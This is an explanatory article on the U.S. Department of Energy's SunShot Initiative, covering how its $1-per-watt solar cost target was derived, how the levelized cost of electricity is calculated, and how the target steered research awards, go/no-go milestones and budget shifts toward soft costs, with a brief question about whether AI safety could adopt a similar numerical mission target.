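# The SunShot Initiative and numerical targets for research missions, from solar cost to AI safety

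## What was the SunShot Initiative?

The SunShot Initiative was a U.S. Department of Energy program to make solar power cheap enough to compete with other sources of electricity without subsidies. On 4 February 2011, Energy Secretary Steven Chu set out its goal of cutting the total cost of photovoltaic systems, which turn sunlight directly into electricity, by about 75% before the end of the decade. For large solar plants, that meant roughly $1 per watt. According to the department's *DOE Pursues SunShot Initiative to Achieve Cost Competitive Solar Energy by 2020* (2011), a plant at that price would produce electricity for roughly 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

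Solar power met less than 0.1% of American electricity demand in 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *SunShot Vision Study* (2012), an analysis of what would follow if the program succeeded. By then, the department had put more than $1 billion into solar research over the previous ten years, and the cost of solar had dropped 60% since 1995. SunShot's goal was less than half the price in the department's existing goal, which was $2.20 per watt by 2016. Department staff expected the industry to reach $2.20 without a new program, according to the department's *$1/W Photovoltaic Systems* (2010).

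Many people in the solar industry thought this was absurd. Minh Le, who later directed the department's solar office, told Merchant in *Can a new SunShot push the US toward 100% clean energy?* that the feedback from industry was "that we were crazy." Le had come to government from the panel maker Evergreen Solar and knew that an American panel alone cost more than SunShot's target for a complete plant.

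### The name and the people behind it

The name echoes the "moon shot", President Kennedy's 1961 pledge to land a person on the Moon before the decade was out. Chu drew the parallel at length in *SunShot Summit*, a 2012 speech to researchers and companies. He read aloud a passage from September 1962 in which Kennedy argued that the goal would "organize and measure the best of our energies and skills."

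A price can serve both of those purposes, though it is harder to measure than a Moon landing, which anyone with a television could see. The price of solar power varies from plant to plant, so somebody has to decide which plants to count and which costs to include.

Chu, a physicist, was the program's public advocate. The department's solar office, then called the Solar Energy Technologies Program and later the Solar Energy Technologies Office, handled the day-to-day work. Its manager, John Lushetsky, gave a presentation on the prospects for solar at $1 per watt six months before the launch (Lushetsky 2010, *The Prospect for $1/Watt Electricity from Solar*). Ramamoorthy Ramesh, SunShot's director in 2012, described the effort as also including the Office of Science, which funds basic research, and ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy projects.

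### What the price includes

A watt is a unit of power, which is how fast a device makes or uses electricity. A kilowatt-hour is an amount of electricity, such as the amount a 1,000-watt heater uses in one hour. The watts on a solar panel's label are its peak output in strong sun, and it makes nothing at night. A solar plant's owner pays for capacity in watts and sells electricity in kilowatt-hours, which is why SunShot's goal was stated in both units.

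Installed cost is the full cost of building a solar plant divided by its peak output. In 2010 a home system cost about $6 per watt, so a 5-kilowatt system (5,000 watts) cost about $30,000. Installed cost includes equipment and labor but doesn't account for how much electricity the system will produce.

The levelized cost of energy, or LCOE, is the lifetime cost of a plant divided by the electricity it makes over its lifetime. Suppose a small system costs $1,000 to build and $200 to maintain, and makes 12,000 kilowatt-hours before it wears out. Before discounting, its electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Analysts then discount both the costs and the electricity, giving less weight to amounts further in the future. This raises the LCOE of solar, because the owner pays nearly everything at the start and collects the electricity over decades.

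LCOE therefore depends on much more than the price of the plant. For large plants at the 2010 price of $4 per watt, the U.S. Department of Energy calculated an unsubsidized LCOE of 18 to 24 cents per kilowatt-hour across Phoenix and New York. The difference is largely due to sunshine. Interest rates, taxes, upkeep and the plant's working life also affect LCOE. The targets of $1 per watt and 6 cents per kilowatt-hour are thus equivalent only under particular assumptions, and a plant could meet one but miss the other.

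The bill for a solar installation has three main parts:

- The module is the panel itself. In 2010 about 85% of the market used crystalline silicon, the same material that dominates today.
- The inverter is the power electronics that turn the panel's direct current into the alternating current of the grid. A home system typically has a box of this kind on a wall near the meter.
- The balance of system is everything else, from the brackets that hold a panel to the roof to the crew that bolts them down.

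Much of the balance of system consists of soft costs, the non-hardware costs of labor, permits, inspection, sales, financing and overhead. At the 2012 summit, Chu showed a flowchart of the permitting steps that one large East Coast city required before a homeowner could put panels on a roof. In Germany, Chu said, an owner registered the system on a single online page in about 15 minutes.

These distinctions matter because SunShot set a target price for the finished installation. In 2012 a home system cost about $5.71 per watt, and Chu put the balance of system at 60 to 70% of the cost of a rooftop installation. On those figures, even with free panels, a homeowner would have paid more than twice the SunShot target. A program with a target for panels alone could have met it while rooftop solar remained unaffordable.

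### Three markets, three targets

The headline target of $1 per watt applied only to the utility market, which consists of large plants on open ground that sell power into the grid. The department set separate targets for the commercial market, such as the flat roofs of big stores, and for the residential market, or people's homes. The table gives the prices per watt in 2010 dollars, along with the total prices for the system sizes the department used to model 2010 costs.

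| Market | Example | 2010 price per watt | 2020 target per watt | Example at 2010 price | Example at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 5-kilowatt home roof | $6.00 | $1.50 | $30,000 | $7,500 |
| Commercial | 200-kilowatt store roof | $5.00 | $1.25 | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Utility | 20-megawatt ground plant | $4.00 | $1.00 | $80 million | $20 million |

Small systems cost more per watt because a crew has to drive to each house, a salesperson has to find each customer, and the panels pass through several distributors who each add a markup. The targets also differ because each type of system competes with a different electricity price. A utility plant competes with gas and coal plants at wholesale prices. A rooftop system saves its owner from buying electricity at the higher retail price, so it can cost more per watt and still be worth having.

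SunShot also had a target for concentrating solar power, in which mirrors focus sunlight to make heat that drives a generator. The target was $3.60 per watt for a plant with 14 hours of heat storage. Chu said of the two technologies, "we don't really care which one wins."

### What makes this mission-style funding?

SunShot is an example of mission-style funding, which organizes public or philanthropic research money around one stated outcome rather than a discipline. A chemist, an electrical engineer and a specialist in building permits could all work on lowering the price of a solar plant, though they would otherwise rarely apply to the same grant program.

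Bringing different specialists together isn't enough to make a mission with a target. When the department's staff considered how to run a $1-per-watt effort in 2010, one model they looked at was the "hub", a research center where a varied team works with industry partners. They thought hubs suited individual research problems well, but complained that nobody managed them toward hard targets for price and performance "by a date certain". They thought it might be possible to change that.

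SunShot's goal was a cost target, which is a stated price for a defined product by a stated date that a funder uses to choose and judge research. Governments often make other kinds of promises about technology at the same time. The February 2011 announcement also included a spending pledge of $27 million for nine new projects, which the department could keep by paying out the money, even if solar got no cheaper.

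Chu also tied SunShot to President Obama's goal of doubling the country's clean energy within 25 years. That is a deployment goal, which becomes a quota if a government makes it binding. For a researcher, the problem with a quota is that a government can fill it with expensive equipment if it is willing to pay. Germany built up its solar industry with a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for solar electricity. Such policies can bring costs down by creating a market, but the number of panels installed isn't enough evidence that they have. SunShot's target had to be met "without subsidies" because a tax credit could lower the buyer's bill without lowering the cost of the plant.

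A scientific question is different again, because answering it may not lower the price of solar power. Researchers might ask, for example, what share of sunlight a silicon cell can convert into electricity. In 2012, Chu put the limit for crystalline silicon at about 25%. Knowing the limit is useful, and a more efficient panel spreads the cost of brackets and labor over more watts. But the *Vision Study* noted that some efficiency improvements are too expensive for commercial production.

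SunShot set a target for cost, with adoption expected to follow from lower prices. In the U.S. Department of Energy's modelling, solar would supply about 14% of American electricity demand by 2030 and 27% by 2050 if every SunShot target was met on time. Ramesh, a department official, called this scenario a "best case" and wrote that it was not a prediction that solar would beat its competitors.

Chu also wanted the United States to regain its lead in making solar panels; its share of world shipments had fallen from 42% in 1997 to 4% in 2011. This was one of SunShot's stated aims, but the dollar-per-watt target did not measure it, because the target did not distinguish imported panels from domestic ones. If cheap Chinese panels brought the price down, SunShot could hit its target while American manufacturers kept losing market share.

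### From workshop to reorganization

The main dates run from a meeting in Washington in 2010 to the disappearance of the solar office as a separate body:

- August 2010: The department held a two-day workshop on solar systems at $1 per watt. The discussion paper for it proposed a demonstration by 2017.
- February 2011: Chu launched SunShot, with 2020 as the deadline.
- November 2016: With large plants at about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the department added goals for 2030: 3 cents for utility plants, 4 for commercial systems and 5 for homes. It announced them in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces More than 90% Achievement of 2020 SunShot Goal* (2016).
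- September 2017: The department declared the 6-cent utility target met, three years early. Commercial and home systems were still short of theirs, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017).
- March 2021: The Biden administration brought the 3-cent goal forward to 2025 and set a new one of 2 cents by 2030, in the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Goal to Cut Solar Costs by More than Half* (2021).
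- November 2025: The Trump administration reorganized the department, and the renewables office that had housed solar research vanished from the organization chart, as reported by Groom (2025), in *Trump energy department reorganizes around fossil, nuclear priorities*. The solar office moved into a new Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation, according to McDonald, Hantson and colleagues (2025), in *DOE Releases Updated Agency Structure and Organization Chart*. By summer 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy had merged it with the wind office.

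Much of the solar industry thought the SunShot target was crazy in 2011, but by 2017 the department had declared it met, at least for large plants. The target may have organized research that would otherwise have drifted. The department may also have picked a good moment to set it, since the price was already falling fast. What made this target work as a mission, and could AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have one like it?

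## Where did one dollar per watt come from?

*$1/W Photovoltaic Systems*, a white paper that U.S. Department of Energy staff wrote for the August 2010 workshop, makes the case for $1 per watt. A disclaimer on its cover said it was material for discussion, not government policy. Six months later, Chu made $1 per watt the goal of SunShot.

The staff worked backward from the price that American utilities paid for electricity. They worked out what a solar plant would have to cost for its electricity to match that price, then divided that cost among the parts of the plant.

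### From the price of electricity to the price of a plant

A large solar plant sells its power on the wholesale market, where utilities buy electricity in bulk. Staff estimated that a plant costing $1 per watt could produce electricity for 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would match the wholesale price nearly everywhere in the United States without additional subsidies, and it was about the same as the cost of coal power.

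Wholesale electricity prices were higher in Japan, Germany and Italy, and solar companies concentrated on countries with expensive electricity and generous subsidies. Solar was already attractive there, so manufacturers could raise profits through small improvements. The staff argued for a federal program because they doubted that companies serving those markets would pursue the much lower price that an unsubsidized American plant needed. They didn't expect investors to fund the work either, because venture capital had gone mostly to products that could reach the market in two to four years.

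Prices were already falling quickly. Large plants had cost $8 per watt in 2004, and the staff expected bids to fall below $3.50 by the end of 2010 and reach $2.20 in 2016.

Even $2.20 had looked difficult a year earlier. In the first half of 2009, McVeigh, Lausten and colleagues (2010), in *2009 Technical Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, asked 45 solar experts about the department's goals at the time, which included $2.20 per watt for large plants by 2015. Only five experts sent estimates for large plants, and together they gave the goal a better than 10% chance under the planned federal research budget and a better than 20% chance if the budget doubled. Five people is a tiny panel, but they had called the goal very aggressive, and within about a year it was the department's business-as-usual forecast in the white paper, only with a date one year later. It is hard to base a ten-year target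 on forecasts that go out of date this fast.

### Dividing up the dollar

The staff split the price of a large plant, in dollars per watt, into three parts. One of them, power electronics, is mainly the inverter.

| Part | 2010 estimate | 2016, existing course | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module | $1.70 | $1.05 | $0.50 |
| Balance of system | $1.48 | $0.97 | $0.40 |
| Power electronics | $0.22 | $0.18 | $0.10 |
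| Total | $3.40 | $2.20 | $1.00 |

Even at a large plant, free modules would have left $1.70 per watt to pay in 2010.

Much of the last column seems to come from simple proportion rather than an engineering study. The white paper's appendices give a slightly different split of 48 cents for the module, 44 for the balance of system and 8 for the inverter. Dividing each figure in the 2016 column by 2.2 gives the same three numbers, so the staff apparently shrank every part of their 2016 forecast equally until the total came to a dollar. They did this openly within the module, where they kept the proportions they expected in 2016. That left 22 cents for materials, 9 for factory equipment, 5 for labor and 11 for profit margins.

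The one-dollar target came first and was not calculated from existing designs or price estimates. Dividing it into parts, including 50 cents for the module and 40 cents for installation, showed each group of specialists roughly how much they would have to cut costs.

The staff did consider how to make those cuts. At a typical 20-megawatt plant, a crew of 100 people needed six months to cover about 150 acres, and their labor added 10 to 15 cents per watt. The staff wanted labor down to about 5 cents. They pointed to combine harvesters, which can work through 200 acres in a day, and suggested a machine that would dig the post holes, set up the racks, mount the modules and connect the wires. They also suggested unrolling flexible modules across a field, the way farmers lay plastic sheeting over strawberries.

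Inverters lasted 10 to 15 years in a plant with an expected life of 30, so the owner had to buy at least one replacement. One reason for their short life was a type of capacitor, a component that stores charge, with a failure rate ten times that of the alternative. To meet the goal, an inverter had to cost less than half as much and last as long as the modules.

The target also left less room for profit. A silicon module cost $1.70 per watt in 2010, and the staff attributed 62 cents of that to the margins of the companies that made the wafers, cells and modules. If competition reduced those margins, the price would move closer to the target even with the same technology.

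### Turning dollars per watt into cents per kilowatt-hour

The white paper gives two estimates of what electricity from a $1-per-watt plant would cost. The opening page gives 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the figure the staff compared with wholesale prices. The cost table lists 3.8 cents, down from 13.9 cents in 2010. The LCOE formula shows how both estimates can be right.

Written out with the discounting, it is:

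LCOE = [C + Σ Mₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ] ÷ [Σ Eₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ]

C is the cost of building the plant, Mₜ is the cost of upkeep in year t, and Eₜ is the electricity the plant generates in year t. The discount rate, r, is roughly the yearly return that the plant's lenders and investors require. Each sum runs from the first year of the plant's life to its last.

If upkeep is left aside and the plant makes the same amount of electricity, E, in each of its N years, the formula becomes simpler:

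LCOE = C ÷ (E × A), where A = [1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴺ] ÷ r

A converts N years of output into a smaller number of years at full value. At a discount rate of 7%, for example, 30 years of electricity count as 12.4 years.

Analysts calculate E from the capacity factor, which is a plant's actual output as a share of what it would make running at full power all the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so one kilowatt of solar with a capacity factor of 28% makes 0.28 × 8,760, or about 2,450 kilowatt-hours a year.

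A plant at $1 per watt costs $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Each kilowatt produces 2,450 kilowatt-hours a year. Over 30 years, discounted at 7%, that is worth 12.4 years of output, or about 30,400 kilowatt-hours. Dividing $1,000 by that gives 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The department's table adds 0.3 cents for upkeep, which brings the total to 3.6 cents, close to the table's 3.8.

In a cloudier place, with a capacity factor of 20%, the plant makes about 1,750 kilowatt-hours a year. If its investors also want a 9% return, A falls to 10.3. The discounted output is then about 18,000 kilowatt-hours, and the cost rises to 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The next table gives all four combinations of capacity factor and return for the same $1,000 plant, before upkeep.

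| Discount rate | 28% capacity factor | 20% capacity factor |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3.3 cents | 4.6 cents |
| 9% | 4.0 cents | 5.6 cents |

This is probably why the white paper has two figures. A note under its cost table gives a capacity factor of 28% for 2016, which is very high. In *Technology Advances Needed for Photovoltaics to Achieve Widespread Grid Price Parity* (2015), Jones-Albertus, Feldman and colleagues calculated that a plant with fixed modules in Daggett, California, one of the best places for solar in the country, makes 1,880 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt in a year, a capacity factor of about 21%. In Kansas City, which has only moderate sun, the capacity factor is about 17% for a fixed plant and about 20% for one with modules that turn to follow the sun. The claim of 5 to 6 cents was about most of the country, so it had to hold in places like Kansas City.

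Jones-Albertus and colleagues also listed the assumptions that supported that claim when SunShot began: a 30-year life, an 8.6% discount rate, and modules that lose 1% of their output each year. With those assumptions, the formula gives about 5.7 cents for a plant in Kansas City whose panels follow the sun, before upkeep and taxes.

Part of the gap between the white paper's two figures could come from inflation, since the paper has no discount rate for either. In its financing assumptions for the *Vision Study*, the U.S. Department of Energy used a discount rate of 8.6% before removing inflation and 5.5% after. Using 8.6% gives a price that stays fixed in ordinary dollars for 30 years, while 5.5% gives a price in dollars of constant value. For the same $1,000 plant and the same investors, at a capacity factor of 20%, the first price is 5.4 cents and the second is 3.9.

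By 2015, financing was cheaper and modules were more durable, so Jones-Albertus and colleagues calculated that a fixed-tilt plant could cost $1.10 per watt and still reach 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Why silicon was supposed to fall short

The staff thought the modules already on the market would never reach 50 cents per watt, and they expected crystalline silicon to fall no lower than about 73 cents. Even that estimate assumed that cells would turn about 24% of the sunlight hitting them into electricity, and that manufacturers could slice silicon into wafers 80 microns thick, less than half the usual 180, without losing any of it as sawdust.

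The main alternative was cadmium telluride, a compound that manufacturers such as First Solar deposit on glass in a thin layer. The staff estimated that it could cost as little as about 63 cents per watt, on assumptions they called optimistic. To reach that figure, efficiency would have to rise from 11% to 14% and the cost of making each square meter would have to fall by 26%.

If the rest of the plant had met its targets, the total with these modules would have been $1.23 per watt for silicon and $1.13 for cadmium telluride. Cadmium telluride's real advantage would have been smaller, because its less efficient modules needed more land, racks and labor for the same output.

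These limits were based on the cost of raw materials. Bigger factories had made modules much cheaper, but the staff expected those savings to run out, leaving the cost of glass, aluminum, silver and silicon. The solar industry bought these materials at market prices, which it could do little to change.

One way around this was to get more electricity from every square meter of material. Strong sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter. A module that is 25% efficient turns that into 250 watts, so at 50 cents per watt it can sell for $125 per square meter. A typical silicon module in 2010 was 14.4% efficient, so at the same price per watt it would have to sell for $72 per square meter.

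The staff therefore concluded that SunShot's price required an efficiency of at least 25% and a working life of more than 30 years. Even this might not be enough with ordinary materials. At 29% efficiency, which they took to be the theoretical limit for silicon, the budget for materials would be only $68 per square meter. Coated glass could take up to a quarter of that, and frames another quarter.

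They wrote that the winning module "almost certainly" would not use thick glass or much purified silicon. They imagined a thin film on metal foil or plastic, which a factory could print in long rolls like newspaper. The film would also need a new kind of coating, because glass keeps moisture out of most modules. One candidate for the film was CZTS, which replaces the scarce indium and gallium in an existing thin film with zinc and tin.

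The staff also had a commercial reason to favor thin films. They noted that a shift away from silicon wafers would weaken Chinese manufacturers' advantage and might increase American exports. Their list of promising research still included thinner silicon wafers and ways to remove defects from silicon cells.

Two years later, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Vision Study* modelled steady improvement to existing technologies and found that it could bring large plants to $1.70 to $1.90 per watt by 2020, still above the $1 target. The study concluded that SunShot probably needed new technology, and that "the actual technological pathways" were "not known today."

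This forecast was badly wrong about silicon, which sold for about 65 cents per watt and dominated the market by 2015. But the target was a price, so it didn't depend on correctly predicting how to reach it. If the department had set a goal of 25% efficiency without glass, the industry could have made solar power cheap and still missed the goal.

### What would a dollar per watt achieve?

The staff used computer models of the American electricity system to estimate the benefits of reaching $1 per watt by 2020. Solar would supply 14% of the country's electricity in 2030, compared with 1% in the reference case, where prices fell more slowly. Carbon dioxide emissions from power plants would be about 9% lower, and electricity would cost consumers about 2% less. The staff marked these results as preliminary. Their figures for the costs of fossil and nuclear power were placeholders that no one at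 the department had reviewed.

The gap between 14% and 1% is large partly because such models calculate the cheapest mix of power plants. When solar goes from slightly more expensive than gas in some region to slightly cheaper, its share of the mix there jumps from very little to a lot. When the U.S. Department of Energy later tested smaller price cuts of 50% and 62.5%, it found a threshold price below which installations grew much faster.

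The best argument for choosing a particular number, instead of asking researchers to make solar as cheap as possible, is that solar has to reach a certain price to be competitive. Getting halfway there may achieve much less than half of the benefit. But that price depends on what the competition costs, which for 2020 or 2030 was also a forecast. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Vision Study* assumed that natural gas prices would rise by about 50% by 2030. Cheaper gas would have made $1 per watt less competitive than the department expected, even if solar researchers reached that target.

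An average wholesale price is also a crude standard for a plant that works only in daylight. At first, solar power is worth more than the average, because plants produce most when demand and prices are high. As more plants are added, they all sell at the same hours and their power becomes less valuable. The U.S. Department of Energy expected this decline to become noticeable after 2030 and to favor solar thermal plants, which can store heat and run in the evening.

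### From a 2017 demonstration to the 2020 targets

By 2017, the white paper's deadline, the staff wanted all the key components working in systems of at least 5 megawatts and the first orders placed for equipment that could deliver $1 per watt. The components also had to be recyclable, and the system had to use elements common in the Earth's crust.

SunShot's later deadline of 2020 may be less of a retreat than it looks, because a demonstration proves that one team can build a plant at a given price, while SunShot aimed to lower the price of solar in general. The staff had assumed in their models that the market would reach $1 per watt in 2020, three years after the demonstration.

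The targets for rooftops also changed. In their models, the staff had assumed $1 per watt for commercial roofs and new homes and $1.40 for existing homes, but the final targets were higher. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Vision Study* divided each target into parts, again in dollars per watt.

| Part | Utility | Commercial | Residential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module | $0.50 | $0.52 | $0.54 |
| Power electronics | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.12 |
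| Balance of system | $0.40 | $0.62 | $0.84 |
| Total | $1.00 | $1.25 | $1.50 |

A homeowner would pay 50 cents per watt more than a utility, and balance-of-system costs account for 44 cents of the difference. Those costs had to fall from about $3.00 per watt in 2010 to $0.84 for the homeowner.

According to the U.S. Department of Energy, each of the three targets would let solar compete in the market it covers. All three are also exactly 75% below the department's 2010 prices, which would be unlikely if each target came from a separate comparison with a different electricity price. The department may have chosen a 75% cut first and then checked that the results were competitive.

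The 75% figure depends on the starting price. The white paper's estimate for a large plant in 2010 was $3.40 per watt, so a fall to $1 is a 71% cut. The *Vision Study* put the best large plants of late 2010 at about $3, which makes the cut 67%.

The U.S. Department of Energy later restated these targets in terms of electricity prices. Its *SunShot Initiative Goals* lists 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for utility plants, 7 for commercial systems and 9 for homes.

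Solar thermal plants had a target of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour from the start. In 2009 the U.S. Department of Energy had been aiming for 9 cents by 2020. It chose 6 because that was the estimated price of baseload power, the steady supply that a grid needs around the clock.

The matching target for solar thermal plants could be higher, at $3.60 per watt compared with $1 for photovoltaics, because a plant with 14 hours of heat storage can keep running long after sunset. The department assumed a capacity factor of 67%, so each kilowatt would produce about 5,800 kilowatt-hours a year. With interest during construction, the plant would cost $3,770 per kilowatt. Over 30 years at 7%, that comes to 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Upkeep of $40 per kilowatt a year adds another 0.7 cents, for a total of about 6 cents.

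The U.S. Department of Energy (2014) put the existing cost at 21 cents per kilowatt-hour. To reach 6 cents, the price of the mirrors had to fall from $200 per square meter to less than $75, and the part of the plant that turns heat into electricity had to become more than 50% efficient, up from 40%. The department's model plant used a turbine driven by hot, pressurized carbon dioxide instead of steam. As of 2012, no one had built such a turbine beyond pilot scale.

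## How did the target decide what was funded?

SunShot's target was a price of a dollar per watt for a solar plant, which no single research project funded by the solar office could achieve. The office had to decide which parts of the problem to work on, who should do the work and when to stop funding it.

### Models for running the program

In the 2010 white paper, U.S. Department of Energy staff criticized research hubs for lacking firm price targets and compared them with three famous efforts outside the energy field.

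SEMATECH was a consortium of American chipmakers, conceived in 1986 out of fear that the country would lose its semiconductor industry to Japan. The companies and the Pentagon's research agency jointly funded it. It drew up detailed roadmaps for the next generation of chips and worked on problems its members shared. The staff admired its speed, since it had a clean room running within 32 weeks. Chipmakers competed on chip design, so they could share this research, much of which concerned factory equipment. But solar manufacturers competed on materials and manufacturing methods, and after talking to them the staff doubted that the model would work for solar.

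Skunk Works, Lockheed's aircraft design team, built a prototype jet in 143 days. The staff thought its success depended on extraordinary leadership, and that the model might need an exclusive relationship with one company. The Manhattan Project showed that strict management could keep creative scientists focused on a practical device, but it never had to make a product for sale, and the government paid for all of it.

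SunShot needed many rival companies to sell cheaper equipment, so the U.S. Department of Energy mostly ran open competitions. It borrowed some of its methods from ARPA-E, its agency for high-risk projects, as the president's science advisers had recommended. The staff was small: *Revitalizing American Competitiveness in Solar Technologies*, a set of department slides for an advisory board, listed 49 people in January 2012, including contractors and fellows, down from 63 a year earlier.

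### From a call to an award

The slides arrange SunShot's programs by technology readiness level, a scale from 1, for a basic concept, to 9, for a product in full use. Research on new cell materials was at the low end, and prototypes of inverters and mounting hardware were in the middle. Loans and grants for factories were near the top, as was the Rooftop Solar Challenge, which paid local governments to simplify permits.

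According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Tackling Challenges in Solar* (2014), a catalogue of SunShot's projects, staff proposed topics for new programs, debated them, and tested them on industry experts at workshops. The department then published a call for applications.

One funding call drew 202 letters of intent. Staff encouraged 96 of the applicants to continue, and 99 sent full applications. Three experts reviewed each application, and applicants for large sums also took an oral exam. The department made 18 awards. This was probably its 2011 call for more efficient solar cells, since no other call that year had 18 winners. The winners of that 2011 call shared $34.8 million.

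The department also made the process much faster. The slides compare five calls from before SunShot with five from spring 2011:

| Average time since the call opened | Before SunShot | Spring 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 11 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Reviews finished | 26 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Winners announced | 36 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Whole process | 56 weeks | 28 weeks |

The last row presumably includes negotiating the awards. The time to review applications fell from 15 weeks to about four. A price target alone doesn't speed up reviews, but a deadline makes delays matter more. At the old pace, more than one of SunShot's ten years would have passed before a project began.

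### Milestones and the power to stop

Winning a competition only gave an applicant the right to negotiate an award. The applicant and the department then agreed on objectives, milestones and a budget, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The award was usually a cooperative agreement, in which agency staff are much more involved in the work than they are with an ordinary grant.

These agreements divided a project into phases with go/no-go points between them. At each point, the U.S. Department of Energy could refuse to pay for the next phase if the team had missed its criteria. For example, the department's *Phase II Go/No Go Milestones and Technical Metrics Template* for small-business awards required applicants to name a quantity such as module lifetime, the value that would count as success, the month it was due, and the method for measuring and verifying it.

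Staff also checked projects every quarter, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *SunShot Initiative Awardees*. In May 2014, outside reviewers scored 251 of the projects.

### Six cents as a set of engineering requirements

The link between the target and the awards was clearest in solar thermal power, where the goal was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The U.S. Department of Energy divided the 6 cents among the mirrors, the receiver that catches their light, the heat storage and the power plant, allowing each 1 or 2 cents. It then worked out how much each part could cost and how well it had to perform. The department called these figures the "basis" of its solar thermal funding calls.

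| Part | Cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | Under $75 per square meter | 30-year life; works in winds above 85 mph |
| Receiver | Under $150 per kilowatt of heat | Fluid leaves above 650°C; over 90% efficient; lasts 10,000 cycles |
| Power plant | Under $1,200 per kilowatt of electricity | Over 50% efficient, with air cooling |

With the department's assumptions for solar thermal, the LCOE formula turns the power plant's $1,200 per kilowatt into 1.7 of the 6 cents.

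The main solar thermal call resulted in 21 awards worth $44.1 million, and many winners adopted these figures as their goals. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, set out to design a mirror of reflective film on rigid foam and show that it could meet the $75 target. The call also had a category for early ideas not ready for such a test.

### A turbine driven by carbon dioxide

One of the largest awards, $6.8 million, went to a team led by Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit engineering laboratory in Texas. The team wanted to build a one-megawatt turbine driven by hot, pressurized carbon dioxide, like the one in the department's model plant. The turbine was meant to help meet the power plant's targets of 50% efficiency and $1,200 per kilowatt.

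Southwest Research Institute's progress report, *Development of a High Efficiency Hot Gas Turbo-expander* (2013), set out three phases: 18 months of design, 12 of construction and 6 of testing. The department provided $1.9 million for the first phase, and the partners added almost $1 million.

The cost goal soon affected the design. The team had planned to make a heat exchanger by fusing metal powder, a form of 3D printing. A small prototype withstood the pressure, but it was expensive and slow to build. The team switched to a different design and set itself a limit of $50 per kilowatt of heat.

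The department also wanted 50% efficiency with the air at 43°C, because a desert plant has little water for cooling. The team's model predicted exactly 50% at that temperature and 54% at 24°C, which the team considered more realistic for its example site in California.

Southwest Research Institute's final report, *Development of a High-Efficiency Hot Gas Turbo-expander and Low-Cost Heat Exchangers*, gives the go/no-go criteria. They included a predicted turbine efficiency above 86%, and seals and bearings designed to run for more than 24,000 hours between services. Schroeder's *Southwest Research Institute Award $4.9M* reports that the department let the project continue, with another $4.9 million toward a $9.9 million phase of building and testing.

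Early in construction, the team found cracks in the large metal castings for the turbine's casing and had to replace them with welded parts. The project was due to end in July 2015 but ran until December 2018. In the project's last two weeks, the turbine reached its target temperature of 1,320°F (about 715°C) in one test and its target speed of 27,000 revolutions per minute in another. It ran for 37.5 hours in all.

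The team told a 2019 department meeting that the test loop had met all the project's objectives, according to Southwest Research Institute's *Development of a High Efficiency Hot Gas Turbo-Expander* (2019). Its turbine was the hottest of its kind in the world. But the turbine ran for 37.5 hours, which is little evidence of whether the bearings would last for 24,000, and a single experimental machine can't establish the price of a commercial one. The test loop also used a simpler cycle than the planned power plant, so the plant's 50% efficiency was still a prediction.

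A solar receiver from the same part of the portfolio had more mixed results. Sandia National Laboratories used $4.5 million from the department to build a receiver in which sand-like ceramic particles fall through a beam of concentrated sunlight. In the only earlier outdoor tests of such a design, the particles had stayed below 300°C and the receiver had captured half the heat. Sandia's *High Temperature Falling Particle Receiver* (2016) reports temperatures above 700°C, well above the target, and an estimated cost of $125 per kilowatt of heat, below the limit of $150. Efficiency reached 70 to 80%, short of the required 90%, though the researchers expected a larger receiver to reach 90%.

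Both projects gave the department something definite to check years before anyone could build a whole plant. A part's cost was much harder to check than its temperature or speed, because the cost depended on estimates of what a factory would charge.

### How the budget moved

By dividing up the target, the department could also see which parts of the price were furthest from their goals. At the end of 2013, a large photovoltaic plant cost $1.85 per watt, 85 cents above the target, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Modules accounted for only 11 cents of that gap, and soft costs for 54 cents.

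The department had seen this coming. One of its January 2012 slides has the heading "BOS-Soft Costs Will Determine the Future of Solar!!", where BOS stands for balance of system. The solar office's budget, in millions of dollars, then changed as follows:

| Budget line | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photovoltaic research | 150.6 | 56.6 | 42.0 |
| Soft costs | 29.6 | 42.6 | 45.1 |
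| Solar thermal | 43.1 | 48.6 | 61.4 |
| Grid integration | 45.8 | 52.8 | 56.9 |
| Manufacturing | 0 | 44.5 | 67.7 |
| National laboratory facilities | 0 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| Total | 269.1 | 257.1 | 282.3 |

The department's budget line for photovoltaic research fell by $94 million, or nearly two-thirds, in a year. That may overstate how much money the department moved from this research to whatever was delaying progress toward the target, because the lines for manufacturing and laboratory facilities were new in 2014 and the photovoltaic line may have covered some of that work before. If it had covered all of it, the real cut was $37.5 million, or about a quarter.

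Funding for soft costs rose by $13 million, from 11% to 17% of the budget. The increase was consistent with the target, but modest given that soft costs made up almost two-thirds of the remaining gap. More money might not have reduced soft costs proportionally, because 18,000 local jurisdictions controlled permits and the department could not order any of them to change. The department did try to pay for lower soft costs directly, by offering a $10 million prize to companies that installed 6,000 rooftop systems with average soft costs of $1 per watt.

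The target had less influence over some of the remaining photovoltaic money. All of the solar thermal funding went through competitions, but about half of the nearly $200 million photovoltaic portfolio went to the National Renewable Energy Laboratory under direct agreements. One agreement provided $14.2 million for basic support such as equipment and maintenance. SunShot's managers still pressed the laboratory to be more ambitious. They complained that it had pursued small improvements in cadmium telluride cells while efficiency stayed flat for about ten years, and set a new efficiency goal of 23%.

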